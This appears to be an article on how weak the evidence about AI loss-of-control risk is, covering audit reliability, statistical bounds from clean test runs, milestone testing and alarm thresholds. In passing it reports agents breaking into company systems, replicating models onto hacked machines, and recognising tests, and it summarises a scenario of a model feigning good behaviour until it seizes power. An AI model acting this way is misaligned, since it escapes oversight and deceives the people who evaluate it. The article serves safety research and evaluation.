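All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores. However, 79% of all their ratings were "caution", and three people who each chose "caution" at random that often would all choose it about 49% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.24. Another measure of agreement, designed for ratings that fall mostly into one category, was 0.67. The disagreements were mostly small, and one rater chose "reasonable" while another chose "insufficient" on only two of the 75 scores. The raters were not completely independent, though, because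 they may all have seen the same AI-generated notes on each study's weaknesses.

The verdicts are also not independent, because two studies supply six of the 25 pairs, including all those on self-preservation. A flaw in either study would weaken several rows of the table.

Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than negative ones. They argue that this strengthens their main conclusion, since even a selection tilted towards positive results supported only a verdict of "weakly plausible". That is a good argument against a stronger verdict, but even "weakly plausible" could be too strong. Reward hacking has two studies and goal misgeneralisation has one, so one or two overlooked negative results could lower either property to speculative.

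### Tests that are too dangerous to run

To test as realistically as possible whether an agent could steal its own weights and keep copies running while people tried to remove them, researchers would have to give it access to its real weights, an open internet connection and strangers' computers to break into. If the agent succeeded, the researchers would have caused the event they wanted to predict. Responsible researchers therefore use public weights, rented machines or simulations, and each substitute makes it less certain that the result applies to real use.

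Uuk and colleagues conclude that tests of the most dangerous properties may be unable to achieve high external validity. If so, realistic evidence is lacking because researchers cannot safely collect it, and its absence is no reason to think that a system lacks those properties.

This limit explains only part of the table. A study can count as strong with only "caution" for external validity, as the strong study of situational awareness did. The positive studies also lost points for construct or content validity, and researchers can fix some of those problems safely, for example by ruling out memorised answers. But danger can limit content validity too, since leaving out the attack on a well-guarded network makes a replication study safe but also incomplete.

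Accidents can provide the missing realism. The agents that broke into Hugging Face faced a real company with real defenders. But nobody designed that event as an experiment, so there was no comparison to show which conditions mattered. The evidence also came from harm to another company.

### What a clean record leaves open

The coding agent that obeyed 300 times in a row could still disobey up to about 1% of the time. If *n* independent runs produce no failures and *n* is large, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and at that rate a service used a billion times could still fail 1,000 times.

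*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should change a tester's mind. If a tester starts out thinking a model is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 uses or once in 2,000, then after 520 clean prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, the tester should still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would reduce that chance to about 7%. Clean tests are therefore much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. Kaur estimates that even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve the odds of the higher rate if it were below about 1.4 in 100,000.

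These figures assume independent runs, but testers often write many versions of the same prompt. If 1,000 prompts come in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 290 independent prompts. The highest rate consistent with a clean record then rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate. Similarly, 100 attacks by one expert, each building on the last, count as one trial.

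A larger sample does not help if the test differs from real use. A thousand programming runs without a failure put no upper bound on how often an agent will fail when it manages a power grid, unless there is reason to think it behaves similarly in both settings. That reason is weaker if the agent can recognise tests.

### Results that go out of date

Uuk and colleagues searched for studies until August 2025 and published in October 2026. Over those 14 months, agents became able to complete much longer tasks. Bengio and colleagues put the doubling time for task length at seven months on average since 2019, but in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated about four months. During a delay, task length grows by a factor of 2^(delay / doubling time).

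| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 14 months | 4-fold | 11-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |

At the faster rate, if the best agents could complete two-hour tasks when the search ended, the best agents could complete tasks of almost 23 hours by the time the audit came out. Task length is only one measure of ability and does not measure propensity, so this increase does not mean that agents became 11 times as likely to escape control. The true delay is also longer than 14 months, because every study tested models older than the study itself.

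Some of the verdicts already look dated. The audit rates situational awareness "weakly implausible", but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models regularly identified test prompts as tests. The findings differ partly because the audit's definition also covers whether models know facts about themselves. The replication verdict predates the experiments in which newer models copied another developer's model onto machines they had broken into.

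Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that assessments like theirs may systematically lag behind the most capable models. They published their scoring rules in full so that others can apply them to newer studies. Regular updates could reduce the scoring delay to weeks, but researchers would still need time to design and run the experiments.

### Learning from accidents

Other fields have often improved their safety rules after a disaster. Kaur cites medicine, where early regulators took small trials with no observed harm as evidence that a drug was safe. After failures such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, regulators began to require trials large enough to detect harm, with plans registered in advance. The lesson came too late for the people already harmed, but doctors and regulators could still apply it to later drugs.

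If people permanently lose control of an AI system, they may not be able to use what they learn from the failure. Uuk and colleagues consider monitoring after release necessary but insufficient, because people might not detect the worst incidents or be able to trace them to a particular system.

A good record of recovery is also weaker evidence than it seems. If people have recovered from all 20 incidents they know about, the same calculation as for clean test runs shows that up to about 14% of such incidents could still be unrecoverable. Even this estimate assumes that the next incident will resemble the previous ones, which becomes less likely as models improve.

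### Tracking the parts

One reply is that researchers can measure the abilities a complete loss of control would require and act before a model has all of them, so nobody has to observe a complete loss of control first.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way of doing this. Testers divide a dangerous task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and record whether it reaches that milestone. If the agent fails every test, the safety of a long series of real attempts depends on how much progress each failure erases.

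For example, suppose a task has four milestones, and an agent makes 1,000 attempts in total, each with a 1% chance of passing the current milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing the task is about one in 100,000. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in 1,000 attempts, so its chance is about 99%.

The same test record can therefore support very different claims, depending on how much progress a failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that has failed ten times at each of four milestones. If failures erase all progress, the record supports the conclusion, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If failures erase nothing, it supports that conclusion for only ten attempts.

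Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this. Agents that leave each other notes, as OpenAI's did, could raise their chances with each failure. The assumption must also hold in every situation, not just on average. Suppose a company's security system is down one day in ten, and an agent passes each of two milestones on those days and no others. Its average success rate is 10% at each milestone, but its chance of passing both on a given day is also 10%, not the 1% found by multiplying the two rates.

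Researchers can also extrapolate from small samples to large ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is small. The highest probability they find rises predictably as they add queries, so they can forecast what will happen with many more. Their forecasts, which covered behaviours including power-seeking actions, worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This partly solves the problem of rare failures, because queries that produced no failure in testing can still show a raised probability of one. But the method works only if real queries resemble the tested ones and the model does not behave differently during tests.

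Tracking abilities over time also assumes that researchers know which combination of abilities is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to determine whether and how current abilities and propensities would develop into a risk of losing control.

### Partial failures and fixed thresholds

If people lose control gradually, they should see smaller failures before a permanent one, and the incidents of 2026 could be examples. This is a good reason to investigate them carefully, but the warning is useful only if the time between the small failures and the permanent one is longer than people need to respond. Suppose agents start causing noticeable incidents when they can complete tasks one-eighth as long as those a permanent loss of control would require. If task length doubles every four months, it takes three doublings to close the gap, so people have a year to respond. An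 investigation that took as long as the audit would finish two months too late.

The small failures also need to share a cause with the large one. An agent that deletes a database because it confused two names reveals little about whether another agent would hide a copy of itself. And not every dangerous system will fail in small ways first. Uuk and colleagues summarise researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that a model might behave well throughout training to gain people's trust, then seize power after release. In that scenario, there would be no small failures to record before it was too late.

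People may also take so long to agree on what a result means that they miss the chance to act on it. Fixed thresholds address this problem by letting a company or regulator decide beforehand which result will trigger which response. Kaur recommends that developers publish their decision criteria before testing, so that they cannot reinterpret an inconvenient result afterwards.

Thresholds work only if they are set in the right place and people respect them. Bengio and colleagues consider it difficult to determine how dangerous a model must be before safeguards should become mandatory. Abilities can also interact, so that people do not notice when a model has become dangerous enough to need safeguards. For example, a model below the thresholds for both hacking and persuasion might still get into a network by talking an employee into revealing a password. Once a test score has legal or commercial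 consequences, developers also have a reason to train for the score, which can then improve without the model becoming safer. A company can also change its own thresholds, as Anthropic did when it removed replication from its policy.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may adopt measures that do not work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm they wanted to prevent may happen first. When they should act depends on how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

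Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a regulator can choose between two alarms. The sensitive alarm flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. The strict alarm flags 50% of the dangerous models and 1% of the safe ones. The harm from one false alarm counts as one unit.

| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 5 | 10 |
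| False alarms | 99 | About 10 | 0 |
| Total cost if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm | 109 | 60 | 100 |
| Total cost if a miss is 100 times as bad | 199 | 510 | 1,000 |

The sensitive alarm is clearly the best choice if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, even though 99 of its 108 warnings are false. It is worse than having no alarm if a miss is ten times as bad. The two alarms are equally good when a miss is about 22 times as bad.

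The calculation assumes that people respond to every warning, but they may not when more than nine in ten are false. If they ignored a random half of the sensitive alarm's warnings, its cost in the last row would rise to about 600, and the strict alarm would be better. A regulator therefore also has to consider how many false alarms people will tolerate.

Kaur applies the same reasoning to releasing a model. If releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as delaying unnecessarily, a developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to *L*. If *L* is 100, the chance that it is unsafe must be below about 1%. A developer who starts from even odds therefore needs evidence that reduces them a hundredfold. If an unsafe model fails once in 100 uses and a safe one fails half as often, this takes 915 runs without a failure. If the unsafe model fails once in 10,000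 uses instead, it takes 92,097.

The formula does not specify the starting odds. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 1% needs almost no further evidence to approve the release, while someone who puts it at 50% needs the full hundredfold reduction. Experts disagree at least this much about loss of control, so they could accept the same formula and costs and still disagree about how much testing is enough. The formula also doesn't help anyone who considers a permanent loss of control infinitely bad, because no finite number of clean runs would then justify a release.

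Regulators can make the choice easier by making false alarms less harmful. Pausing a model for a week does much less harm than cancelling it, so weaker evidence can justify a pause. Uuk and colleagues take a similar view of their own verdicts. They think weak evidence of a catastrophic danger calls for independent assessments, incident reporting and better experiments, but warn that overestimating the danger could divert regulators from more immediate harms.

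Whether a pause is long enough depends on what people need to find out. If each run takes an hour and a company can do 1,000 at once, it can complete 92,097 runs in about four days. Finding out whether those runs resemble real use could take much longer.
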